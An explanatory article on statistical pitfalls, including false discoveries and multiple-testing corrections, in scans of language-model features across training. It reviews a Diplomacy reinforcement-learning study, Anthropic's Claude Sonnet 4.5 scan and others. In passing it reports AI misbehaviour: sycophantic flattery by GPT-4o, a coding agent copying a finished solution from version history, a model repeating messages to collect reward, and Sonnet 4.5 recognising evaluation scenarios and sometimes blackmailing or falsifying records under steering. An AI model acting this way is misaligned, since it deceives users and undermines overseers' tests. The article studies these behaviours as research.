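# False discoveries when scanning thousands of behavioral features for training-time trends

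## What is a scan for training-time trends, and what can a flagged feature wrongly claim?

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers over many steps, and any step can change how the model behaves, in intended or unintended ways. Researchers use a scan for training-time trends to find these changes without deciding beforehand what to look for. They measure thousands of features of the model or its outputs at several points in training. A feature is one measured quantity, such as how much a text has to do with royalty or how often it contains an apology. The researchers score each feature by how closely it follows training step, or by how much it differs between an early point and a late one. They then read the top of the resulting list, and the features there are called flagged features.

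People can easily read too much into a flagged feature, because a high score can come from chance, a change in the measuring instrument, an accident of one training run, or a real change that has been mislabeled.

### Why not test a fixed list of behaviors?

Developers mostly check models with evaluations, which are sets of prompts with a way to score the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) points out that an evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a problem that the company's evaluations missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Before launch, the evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group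 of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so no score contradicted the good results, and OpenAI launched the update. It began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout.

Sycophancy was already a known worry, but nobody had a test for the habit described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Successive models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI learned this almost by accident. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and while the company was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to add the word to the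 check.

A second language model asked to look for problems in the outputs can miss them. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed such a judge an action in which a coding agent searched a project's version history, which contained the finished solution. The judge rated this a routine step, and identified it as cheating only after the researchers gave it the report of the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

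A scan instead covers a broad range of behaviors. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing evaluation covers. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that comparing the internals of successive models could have flagged the sycophantic update before its public release.

### From a training run to a list of features

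Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the whole procedure to a real training run. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. A program scored the model's play, and training made high-scoring play more likely.

A scan needs material from known points in training. This can be checkpoints (copies of the model at particular steps) or rollouts (complete outputs or episodes the model produced at a given step). Yan and colleagues took 900 rollouts, each a full game, with 36 from each of 25 training steps.

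Then come the features. Many scans get them from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), it represents the token internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list x as a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from a:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂a + b₂

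Here σ is a simple function that sets some entries to zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's so that x̂ is close to x while only a few entries of a are active. As a result, single entries tend to have a recognizable meaning. For example, one might be active on text about dogs and little else. Each entry is a feature that no one had to specify in advance.

The activations can come from a model other than the one being trained. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass text from any source through a fixed "reader" model with its own SAE, which tags the text with thousands of concepts. Yan and colleagues used this approach on a Qwen model they trained, running the text of its games through Google's Gemma 3 with an SAE of about 262,000 features. This approach can detect only changes that appear in the text. Kempf and colleagues compared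 the outputs of an ordinary model with those of a version trained to assume that its user is female. Their methods missed the assumption entirely because the model never expressed it in its outputs on the prompts they used.

A feature can also be a behavior described in words and scored by a language model. Kempf and colleagues had a language model note how two models' answers to the same prompt differed. They grouped similar notes, turned each group into one hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more", and had a judge model check the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. On the same data, this method gave more abstract descriptions than an SAE did. It also showed that a model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 after one bout of training, a large change that the SAE-based list missed.

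The scan uses a single number per feature for each rollout. A game in the Diplomacy data runs to about 50,000 tokens, and Yan and colleagues summarized each feature's activity over a game in four ways: whether the feature was active at all, its maximum, its mean, and its sum. A sum grows with the length of the game even if the model's style stays the same, and a yes-or-no score can't show a trend in a feature that is active in every game.

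The remaining steps are to correlate each feature's numbers with training step, sort the features by the result, and have a language model label the top ones. Jiang and colleagues give their labeling model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not. Yan and colleagues combined two kinds of correlation with the four ways of condensing, which makes eight scores per feature and about two million in total.

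A scan that compares only two checkpoints doesn't need the correlation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes such a scan. Anthropic trained an SAE on a copy of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For each of six datasets, it then listed the ten features whose activation rose most between an early copy and the final model.

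### What the score measures

Take an invented run with six rollouts, one each from steps 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600. A feature with the label "apologizing" scores 2, 3, 5, 4, 7 and 9 on them. Spearman correlation asks how well the order of the scores matches the order of the steps, ignoring their size. The scores have ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 6, against 1 to 6 for the steps. With d for the difference between the two ranks of a rollout and n for the number of rollouts, and no ties, the formula is

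ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94.

A perfectly rising series gives 1, a perfectly falling one gives −1, and a series with no upward or downward tendency gives something near 0.

How impressive a correlation of 0.94 is depends on how likely it would be if there were no real trend. A null hypothesis is the statement that an effect is absent, and a test is an attempt to reject it. For example, in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind researchers told an automated investigator to presume that two models are identical until it had strong evidence to the contrary. For the apologies, the null hypothesis is that the scores are unrelated to training step, in which case all 720 possible orders of the six scores are equally likely. Only six of those orders give a correlation of 0.94 or more: the perfect rise and the five orders that differ from it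 by one swap of neighbors. Another six fall just as steeply. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a trend at least this strong in either direction, which here is 12 in 720, or about 0.017.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. But if a scan tested 6,000 features and none were related to training step, about 300 would on average have a p-value this low, and they would fill the top of the list. Statistical corrections tighten the threshold as the number of tests grows. The p-value calculation also treats the rollouts as independent, and rollouts from neighboring training steps may well not be.

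A false discovery is a flagged feature for which the null hypothesis is true. The relevant null hypothesis depends on what someone concludes from the flag.

### Three claims in one flag

A reader who finds "apologizing, rising, p = 0.017" on a list usually concludes three things. The difference claim is that the model behaves differently at these late steps than at the early ones. The repeat claim is that training pushes the model in this direction and would do so again in another run. The label claim is that the behavior that changed is apologizing. The p-value bears only on the difference claim, and only partly.

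The null hypothesis for the difference claim is that the model at step 600, given the same prompts and measured in the same way, would score the same on average as the model at step 100. Even if that hypothesis is true, a trend can appear by chance or because something else changed during training. Suppose the apology scores come from a judge model, and halfway through the run its provider replaces it with a version that gives the same apology a higher score. The change of judge would then produce the trend. The difference claim would be false, but this kind of training could still increase apologizing in most runs, though not measurably in this one by step 600, and "apologizing" could still be the right label for what the judge scores. The Diplomacy data raises a similar question, because about 60 percent of the features correlated positively with training step. The model may have picked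 up many habits, but longer games would also raise some of the scores without the model doing more of anything per sentence.

For the claim that the trend would repeat in another run, the null hypothesis is that the feature does not change on average across runs, and that it drifted upward in this run because of the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) or some other accident. More rollouts from the same run do not help, because the same seed or accident affected all of them. The rise in apologies could be real and correctly labeled in this run but not appear in the next.

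Yan and colleagues found a roughly similar case in two training runs on the same game. One run kept improving and the other stalled, although their rewards were indistinguishable until step 9. From step 6, one feature moved sharply in the good run and stayed flat in the bad one. This feature turned out to track correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. A scan of the good run alone would have suggested that this training teaches the model to end its phases. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell which outcome is typical.

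Finding the cause of a trend in training also supports the claim that the trend would repeat in a new run. OpenAI did this for the goblin trend. It compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. A reward with that bias would presumably push the same way in a new run, but only another run could establish how strongly.

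The null hypothesis for the label claim is that the named behavior stayed the same and the feature rose because of something else that activates it. For example, the "apologizing" feature may be active on the word "unfortunately", which the model has started using to note its own failed moves. The rise would then be real, and ten more runs would reproduce it, but the model would be no more apologetic than before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this type of error "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about.

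Published lists of flagged features probably include some with misleading labels. In Anthropic's scan, the feature that rose most on an evaluation about financial crimes is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", which a person chose to replace the automatic label. It is hard to believe that sexual roleplay increased on that evaluation. The problem is milder in the goblin investigation, where raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same tic, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A feature labeled "creature tics" would have counted the frogs too.

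### What the errors cost

A false discovery wastes the time of whoever investigates it. It can also lead developers to change training for the wrong reason. OpenAI dealt with the goblin habit by removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data, which made sense because the company had found the cause. If it had picked the wrong cause, the same remedies would have thrown away useful data and left the habit in place. And if most alarms are false, people stop reading them and miss the real ones.

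Missed changes become more of a problem the longer they last. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, so GPT-5.5 picked up the habit too, and OpenAI had to instruct it not to mention them. That habit was harmless, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after it scored well on tests, was more harmful.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in safety auditing, missing a feature is worse than raising a false flag, and they accept that their method raises more false flags. Their argument is persuasive when flags are quick to check. In the *Hodoscope* case studies, each discovery took under ten minutes and required reading at most twelve actions, because anyone who reads an agent's commands can see it copying the answer. Reading examples can also expose a bad label, but it cannot show whether a trend would recur. That requires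 another training run, and training cost about $30,000 in the Diplomacy project and costs far more at a frontier developer.

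## What have scans of training runs reported, and how were the reports checked?

The Diplomacy scan had an unusual number of checks: an automated test, two studies with people and an experiment on new games. Yan and colleagues trained the model in two runs of 25 steps, with 128 games per step. The scan used a sample of 900 of the 3,200 games from the run that kept improving.

Two million scores are too many to read, so the researchers used language models to narrow the list. The model that labeled the top features also rated each one from 1 to 5 for "interestingness". The researchers told it to give a 5 only to things like bugs in the game environment, failure modes and significant learned behavior, and a 1 only to formatting and punctuation. They dropped every feature rated below 3, then had a model group the rest by similarity and write one hypothesis per group. For example, four features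 that respond to Napoleon, royal titles and similar things led to the hypothesis that the model playing France increasingly talks like an emperor.

Filtering features by how interesting they look does not test whether their trends are real. It keeps chance trends that have dramatic labels and removes real shifts in punctuation. The filter is understandable, though, because many SAE features are "boring", as Anthropic's interpretability researchers complain in the Transformer Circuits Thread, in that they track syntax or particular tokens.

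For comparison, Yan and colleagues also looked for trends without an SAE. One language model summarized each game, then summarized those summaries for each training step, and another model proposed 14 hypotheses from the results. These were mostly about strategy, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany, while the SAE hypotheses were mostly about style: ultimatums, foreign languages, and the phrases "my territory" and "your domain".

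### The 90 percent figure

To test each hypothesis, the researchers showed a judge model two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked it to guess which came later. In a separate trial, the judge also saw the hypothesis. They used three judge models and 50 pairs of passages per hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as significant if it raised accuracy with p below 0.05 on McNemar's test, which compares how many wrong guesses the hypothesis corrected with how many correct guesses it made wrong.

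Of the 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 (90 percent) passed, compared with 9 of 20 hypotheses from single features and 3 of 14 from the summaries.

The trouble is how the researchers picked the passages. If a hypothesis predicted that a behavior increases, they took the late passage from a place where the feature was strongly active, and the early passage at random. Suppose that imperial talk appears in 10 percent of passages at every stage of training, so that there is no trend at all. The late passage contains imperial talk because the researchers selected it that way. Nine times in ten the early passage has none, and a judge who has just read "imperial talk increases" answers correctly. In the remaining cases both passages contain it and the judge has to guess. Accuracy with the hypothesis is then

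0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 percent,

against 50 percent without it. That is a gain of 45 points for a trend that doesn't exist.

If imperial talk instead rose from 5 percent of passages to 20 percent, the same procedure would give an accuracy of 97.5 percent and a gain of 47.5 points, almost the same as if imperial talk had not risen at all. The imperial hypothesis gained 46.8 points in the actual test, which is consistent with either case.

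Choosing both passages at random fixes this, because the hypothesis then doesn't improve the judge's accuracy when there is no trend. With the rise from 5 to 20 percent, imperial talk appears only in the late passage in 19 percent of pairs and only in the early one in 4 percent. The judge guesses on the other 77 percent. Accuracy is 0.19 + 0.77 × 0.5 = 57.5 percent, so a real and fairly large trend produces a modest gain of 7.5 points under a fair test.

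Yan and colleagues also ran the test with random passages as a check. The average gain for features was 7.0 points with random passages and 8.0 with selected ones, and for the summary hypotheses it was 8.3 with both. Selection therefore seems to have added only about a point to the average gain in that comparison. But the comparison gives no separate figure for the grouped hypotheses. The five grouped examples printed from the main test gained between 34 and 53 points, and selection could matter most for gains that large. The researchers also do not report how many hypotheses pass with random passages, so the 90 percent figure in the abstracts of both the preprint and the conference version has no such check. They preferred selected passages because random ones require a larger sample and because they wanted to match their study with human readers.

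Yan and colleagues also report that the three judges hardly agreed with each other before seeing a hypothesis and agreed well afterwards. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. They take this as a sign of a genuine shared signal. It may be, but three judges who all pick the passage that matches the description would agree just as well. Agreement also means that three verdicts on one pair carry less information than three independent verdicts, so pooling them makes the p-values too small.

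The paper mentions no adjustment of those p-values for testing 63 hypotheses. If all 63 had been worthless and the test otherwise sound, about 1.6 would be expected to pass by chance, because the threshold was 5 percent and only the half of chance results with a positive gain would count. Since 38 passed, the lack of a correction at this stage is a minor problem. The printed p-values are also odd. One single-feature hypothesis has a gain of 35 points and a p-value of 0.071, but on 150 verdicts a gain that size would give a p-value below 0.0001 however the individual verdicts fell. Either the test used far fewer verdicts than the paper describes, or the researchers applied a correction that they didn't report. The team's blog post, *Data Centric Interpretability for LLM Based Multi Agent*, gives 100 trials per hypothesis instead of 50, which would make the expected p-value even lower.

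A bigger worry is that the hypotheses and the test passages came from the same run. If a feature was high in the late games by chance, it will also be high in new passages from those games. About 2,300 games from the successful run were not in the scan. Yan and colleagues could have reserved them as confirmation data, which is kept out of the scan and used only once, to test what the scan flagged. This could have exposed trends that came from the chance selection of the 900 scanned games, but not trends that arose by chance in the run itself.

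The pass rate for grouped hypotheses was also stable. It was 94 percent when the researchers added features from other layers, other model sizes and summarized versions of the games, and about the same when they dropped the interestingness filter or looked for features that follow reward instead of training step. This stability could mean that the method is reliable or that almost anything can pass the test. Running the test on groups of features with no trend would have shown which explanation was right.

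Some features have better evidence. To check the Napoleon group, the researchers had a language model write 20 to 50 keywords per feature, then counted those keywords in the trained model's messages and diary entries, adjusting for length. The counts rose along with the features. A word count has its own limitations, but it doesn't depend on the SAE, and the adjustment rules out longer games as the explanation. I would trust it more than the judges' 46.8 points as evidence that the model in this run talked more like an emperor late in training than early.

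### What people could do with the hypotheses

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it was helpful. They rated the summary hypotheses helpful 90 percent of the time, the grouped ones 85 percent, and the single features 63 percent.

The hypotheses ranked differently when people had to use them. In a second study, 32 volunteers played the guessing game themselves, first without hypotheses and then with them, on the same pairs of passages. Accuracy without a hypothesis was about 48 percent, close to chance. Of 18 hypotheses, 8 raised accuracy and 10 lowered it. "Spheres of Sovereignty", the habit of dividing the map into mine and yours, raised it to 100 percent, and imperial roleplay raised it to 83 percent. Of the six hypotheses from the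 summaries, only the one about Germany helped, and the one that the model struggles less with its tools lowered accuracy to zero.

The study collected only 277 answers, about half of them with a hypothesis, or roughly eight per hypothesis. Someone who guesses eight times gets at least six right, or at least six wrong, 29 percent of the time, so guessing alone would produce results this extreme for about five of the 18 hypotheses, compared with the 11 observed. The hypotheses probably did affect people's answers, for better and for worse, but each came with only five pairs of passages, and some pairs may have been misleading. The printed gains can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because all of them use the pooled 48 percent as the baseline instead of the baseline for the same pairs.

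With the hypothesis about foreign languages, the judge models gained 34 points, while the volunteers lost 28. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the volunteers' pairs contained no foreign language. They conclude that features which seem interesting and helpful "may be worse than useless to humans". The experts' ratings are therefore weak evidence that a trend is real. The test may have been unfair to the summaries, because a claim about strategy over a whole game is hard to check in 250 tokens.

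### Duplicate messages and an early warning

The project's most convincing discovery, though a small one, was that the model had learned to send the same message repeatedly. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during the game's movement phases. A feature revealed the repetition, and while investigating it by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. They confirmed both behaviors by searching the text for repeats.

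The text search supports both the difference claim and the label claim because it finds repeated messages without relying on the SAE. The reward also explains why the model repeated messages, so another run with the same reward would probably produce them again. The repeated diary entries are harder to explain. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit of repeating messages spilled over into diary entries, where repetition was not rewarded. The model might instead have become more repetitive in general. A run without the message reward would help to decide between these explanations.

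The early-warning result needs more caution. At each training step, the researchers fitted a simple classifier on 20 features to tell the good run's games from the bad run's. They measured it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random game from the good run above one from the bad run, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC reached 0.8 at step 6, three steps before the rewards separated, and was nearly perfect after step 9. Most of the classifier's performance came from one feature, which represents ending a phase.

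To guard against overfitting, they trained the classifier on four fifths of the games and tested it on the rest, in rotation. This shows that the classifier can recognize new games from these two runs, but not that it can recognize a failing run. A classifier could separate the two runs using any lasting difference between them, even one unrelated to the outcome. The feature does have a plausible connection to failure, since a model that can't end a phase will play badly. It is therefore worth watching in the next Diplomacy run, which would be the first real test of the warning.

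### Did the discovered behaviors improve play?

Yan and colleagues also added ten of the behaviors, with three example messages each, as advice in the system prompt of an untrained model playing France. The model's average score rose from 38.20 with the standard prompt to 43.65 with the advice, an increase of 14.2 percent. The paper reports ten games per condition, standard deviations of 2.24 and 8.06, t = 2.91 and p = 0.006.

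The t-value is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, and those figures are enough to recompute it:

t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/10 + 2.24²/10) = 5.45 / 2.65 ≈ 2.06.

With ten games per condition, this gives a p-value of about 0.054 if the test assumes equal spreads and about 0.065 if it doesn't, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Twenty games per condition would give the printed 2.91. The researchers may have played 40 games and described them wrongly, or entered the wrong number in the formula.

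Even a solid result would provide little evidence about the scan. The control prompt contained no advice, so any sensible Diplomacy tips might have helped as much. The paper attributes all ten behaviors to the SAE, but two of them, the focus on Germany and the preference for risk, match hypotheses from the summaries and not from the SAE. Advice can also improve play whether or not the model learned the same behavior in training.

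### The scan of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic scanned the model to investigate whether it behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Over the course of training, the model's outputs had increasingly included remarks that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic wanted to know whether a similar change was happening inside the model.

Its top-ten lists compare an early snapshot with the final model, using each feature's average activation over all tokens of a dataset. Four of the lists cover scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or falsifying records. In these lists, four features stood out to the researchers, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They fill 10 of the 40 places, and "fake or suspicious content"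 is in the top five of all four lists. None of the four features appears in the top ten for ordinary chat questions or the sycophancy test.

This consistency is some evidence against a chance fluctuation, which would be unlikely to favor the same feature four times. But the lists have no p-values or error bars, and they cover a very large number of features (the index numbers run past one million). A feature for colons in a data format and one for "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" each appear in three of the four lists. The researchers already knew that the model was talking more about tests, and they picked out the features that fit.

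If the final model's answers include "this is a test", features for fakery will be active on those words, and a rise in their activity would reveal nothing beyond what is in the answers. To avoid this problem on one dataset, the "synthetic honeypots", Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots. "Fake or suspicious content" still ranked first. However, these prompts closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so the model may have learned to recognize that kind of scenario rather than tests in general.

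Two other datasets served as comparisons. On ordinary pretraining documents, the features hardly changed, which suggests that the SAE was not drifting in general. On random chat questions, the features changed a lot, but most of the change was in those for chat formatting, such as one for the colon after "Human". So a large change between snapshots can be real but irrelevant to safety.

Anthropic followed up by suppressing these features with steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the model's activations. It tested the four features from the scan, six others that seemed related, and four directions derived from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80 percent of the 100 honeypot scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them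 also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features with equal strength affected the mentions less and caused no misbehavior. In a set of financial-crime scenarios, the model never misbehaved, with or without steering.

The random features are a valuable control because they show that not just any disturbance makes the model misbehave. Steering tests whether the features matter in the final model, but not whether they grew during training. Another experiment gives better evidence of that growth. Anthropic took the difference between the two snapshots' predictions for each next word and exaggerated it. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. This method uses no SAE or labels, and its result agrees with the scan.

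Anthropic also notes that no features for deception or secrecy appeared among those that changed, but warns that this is far from conclusive. The warning is justified because a list of ten features omits nearly all of those that changed.

### One dictionary for a whole run

Comparing two snapshots can't show when a feature changed or whether it moved steadily. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed 12,288 features through 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model as it learned to solve math problems. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains a single SAE on activations from all checkpoints together and then leaves it unchanged, so a given feature corresponds to the same direction at every step and retraining the SAE can't create a trend.

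The scan ranked features by drift, the average activation at the last checkpoint minus the average in the original model. About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features whose activation rose respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while those whose activation fell respond to the people, objects and units in the problems. The model had mainly learned to format its answers as required.

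Du and colleagues, unlike those who ran the other scans, repeated the training with other data and other reinforcement learning algorithms. The main features moved in the same direction in the principal runs. One that grew by 0.47 in the first run grew by 0.81 and 0.16 in two others. Across all features, the drifts under four algorithms had an average Spearman correlation of 0.42, and every pair of algorithms agreed to some extent. The features that shrank were more consistent than those that grew. For two of the algorithms, the lists of most-reduced features had an overlap of 0.61 (shared features divided by all features on either list), compared with 0.28 for the lists of most-increased features.

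Some of the 0.42 correlation may arise only because each drift subtracts the same starting value. If the starting value and the two final values were unrelated random numbers with equal spread, the two differences would still correlate at 0.5. This is an extreme case, since activations of related checkpoints are related, but without a comparison against random drift we can't tell how much of the 0.42 reflects what training does. The agreement on the main features is more persuasive, because the researchers could name them and connect them to the format required for reward.

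They also ranked features by how closely their averages followed the reward, and kept those with a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative. The list was again full of formatting features. If the 13 checkpoints were independent, about one unrelated feature in a thousand would pass that threshold by chance, or roughly a dozen of the 12,288. Neighboring checkpoints are far from independent, so the true number is higher.

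The steering experiment is the strongest part of the study. Adding the features that had grown during training to the original model raised the share of answers in the required format from 9 to 60 percent, and the share both correct and in that format from 5 to 19 percent. The trained model reached 53 and 17.5 percent on the same measures. Steering in random directions had no comparable effect. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, from 27.5 to 33 percent, and the confidence intervals overlap. The features seem to produce most of the effect of this short training, which was mostly to get answers into the required format.

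A separate set of features mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 36 to 24 percent, while removing random sets of the same size barely changed it. Adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training.

Du and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their steering analysis reached the opposite conclusion, that the grown features were useless or harmful. That version used larger doses and a grader that ignored format. The new analysis makes more sense, but the reversal shows how much such a result can depend on choices researchers make after seeing some data. The SAE also fails to reproduce about 52 percent of the variance in the activations, so the scan would have missed any change in that part.

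Not every study finds a smooth, concentrated change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the rankings of features at consecutive checkpoints. In a model trained on example answers, the rankings were fairly stable, but under reinforcement learning many features entered or left the top of the list from one checkpoint to the next. The paper interprets this turnover as the gradual formation of new features. Noise also reorders features with nearly equal scores, and repeated measurements of a single checkpoint would show how much reordering to expect from it. Whatever the cause, a scan that compares only two checkpoints may produce a different list if the endpoint changes slightly.

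### Pretraining, where the changes are large

Scans of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, mostly use crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. It produces one shared list of active features but rebuilds each checkpoint's activations separately, using a different vector for each feature at each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

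Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with up to 98,304 features. Most features began to form around step 1,000. Simple features, which respond to the previous word, formed before those that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared three checkpoints at a time in three families of models. They ranked features by their effect on a known grammatical task, such as matching a verb to its subject, then traced at which checkpoint each feature mattered.

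False discoveries are less of a threat here because a model that starts with random weights and learns to produce English changes in almost every respect. Both teams also checked their features by removing them and measuring performance on the task. But they chose those tasks in advance, so their results show that crosscoders can track the growth of known abilities, which is easier than finding an unexpected behavior in a model that has barely changed.

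The table compares the five scans. "Ranking only" means the researchers listed the features with the largest scores and did not test each one for significance.

| Scan | Features scanned | Steps compared | Training runs | Correction for many tests | Confirmation data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | about 262,000, scored in 8 ways | 25 | 1 for the scan, 1 failed run for comparison | none stated | none; new passages from the same run | advice in the prompt |
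| Anthropic | not stated; index numbers exceed 1 million | 2 | 1 | ranking only | none; second method on the same model | steering, with 10 random features as control |
| Du and colleagues | 12,288 | 13 | several, with 4 algorithms | ranking only | other runs from the same starting model | steering and ablation, with random controls |
| Ge and colleagues | up to 98,304 | 32 | 1 for each of 2 models | ranking only | none | ablation on known tasks |
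| Bayazit and colleagues | 16,384 | 3 at a time | 1 for each of 3 models | ranking only | none; crosscoders trained with 3 seeds | ablation on known tasks |

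## How many features will look significant by chance, and what do corrections guarantee?

None of the five teams in the table reports correcting for the number of features it tested. In a scan of 262,000 features, the size of the Diplomacy project's, about 13,100 would have a p-value below 0.05 even if training had changed nothing.

Testing eight scores per feature, as the project does, raises the expected number of false positives to about 105,000. Many of these would belong to the same features, because a feature's mean and maximum activity tend to rise together. If the eight scores always agreed, the scan would flag only 13,100 features. If they were independent, each feature would have a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 percent chance of at least one false positive, and the scan would flag about 88,000 features. The real number is presumably between these two.

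Looking only at the top of the list doesn't solve the problem, because even the strongest correlation can arise by chance. Suppose the scan uses one average per training step and treats the 25 steps as independent observations. A correlation of 0.40 between a feature and training step then gives a p-value of 0.05. But among 262,000 unrelated features, the strongest correlation will exceed 0.79 in half of all scans, which is enough to look like a convincing trend on a chart.

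### Keeping out every false discovery

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below a chosen level α by reporting only features with p ≤ α/m, where m is the number of tests. This works because each unchanged feature has at most an α/m chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passes can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, which is at most α. This holds no matter how the features are related to each other.

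For the Diplomacy-sized scan, the threshold is 0.05/262,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value of an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r over n independent points comes from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With 25 points, t must reach about 7.3, or a correlation of 0.84. Counting all eight scores lowers the threshold to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ and raises the required correlation to 0.87. This increase is small, so there is little reason to leave the extra scores out of the count.

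The number of independent observations matters much more. If all 900 games were independent, a correlation of 0.17 between single games and training step would pass. Whether the effective number is closer to 25 or 900 depends on how much games from the same or neighboring steps resemble each other.

Holm's procedure improves slightly on Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first failure and reports everything before it. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never reports fewer features. The difference is negligible in a large scan, where the threshold has risen by only 0.4 percent after 1,000 features have passed.

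### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A researcher who plans to follow up every flagged feature can usually tolerate a few false leads. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the false discovery rate (FDR) for such cases. If a scan reports R features, of which V are false discoveries, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, where V/R counts as zero if the scan reports nothing. If no feature changed, every reported feature is a false discovery, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. When some features did change, the FDR is usually lower, and a procedure that controls only the FDR can report more features.

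The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit iq/m, where q is the FDR one is willing to accept.
3. Find the last rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that feature and all those ranked before it.

Testing m features at a p-value cutoff of t produces at most mt false discoveries on average. If R features pass the cutoff, mt/R is a cautious estimate of the share that is false. BH sets the cutoff to report as many features as possible while keeping this estimate at or below q.

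The table applies several procedures to ten invented p-values, with α and q both at 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.0050 in every row.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | BH limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit | Storey's q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 | 0.038 |
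| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 0.0490 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.5500 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 | 0.629 |
| 8 | 0.6800 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 | 0.680 |
| 9 | 0.8100 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.9400 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 | 0.752 |

Six p-values are below 0.05. The largest p-value within its BH limit is at rank 4, so BH selects the first four features. These include the feature at rank 3, even though its p-value of 0.0160 is above its limit of 0.0150.

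The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure follows the same steps but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. That sum is 2.9 for ten tests and about 13 for 262,000. With these stricter limits, the guarantee holds for any dependence between the features.

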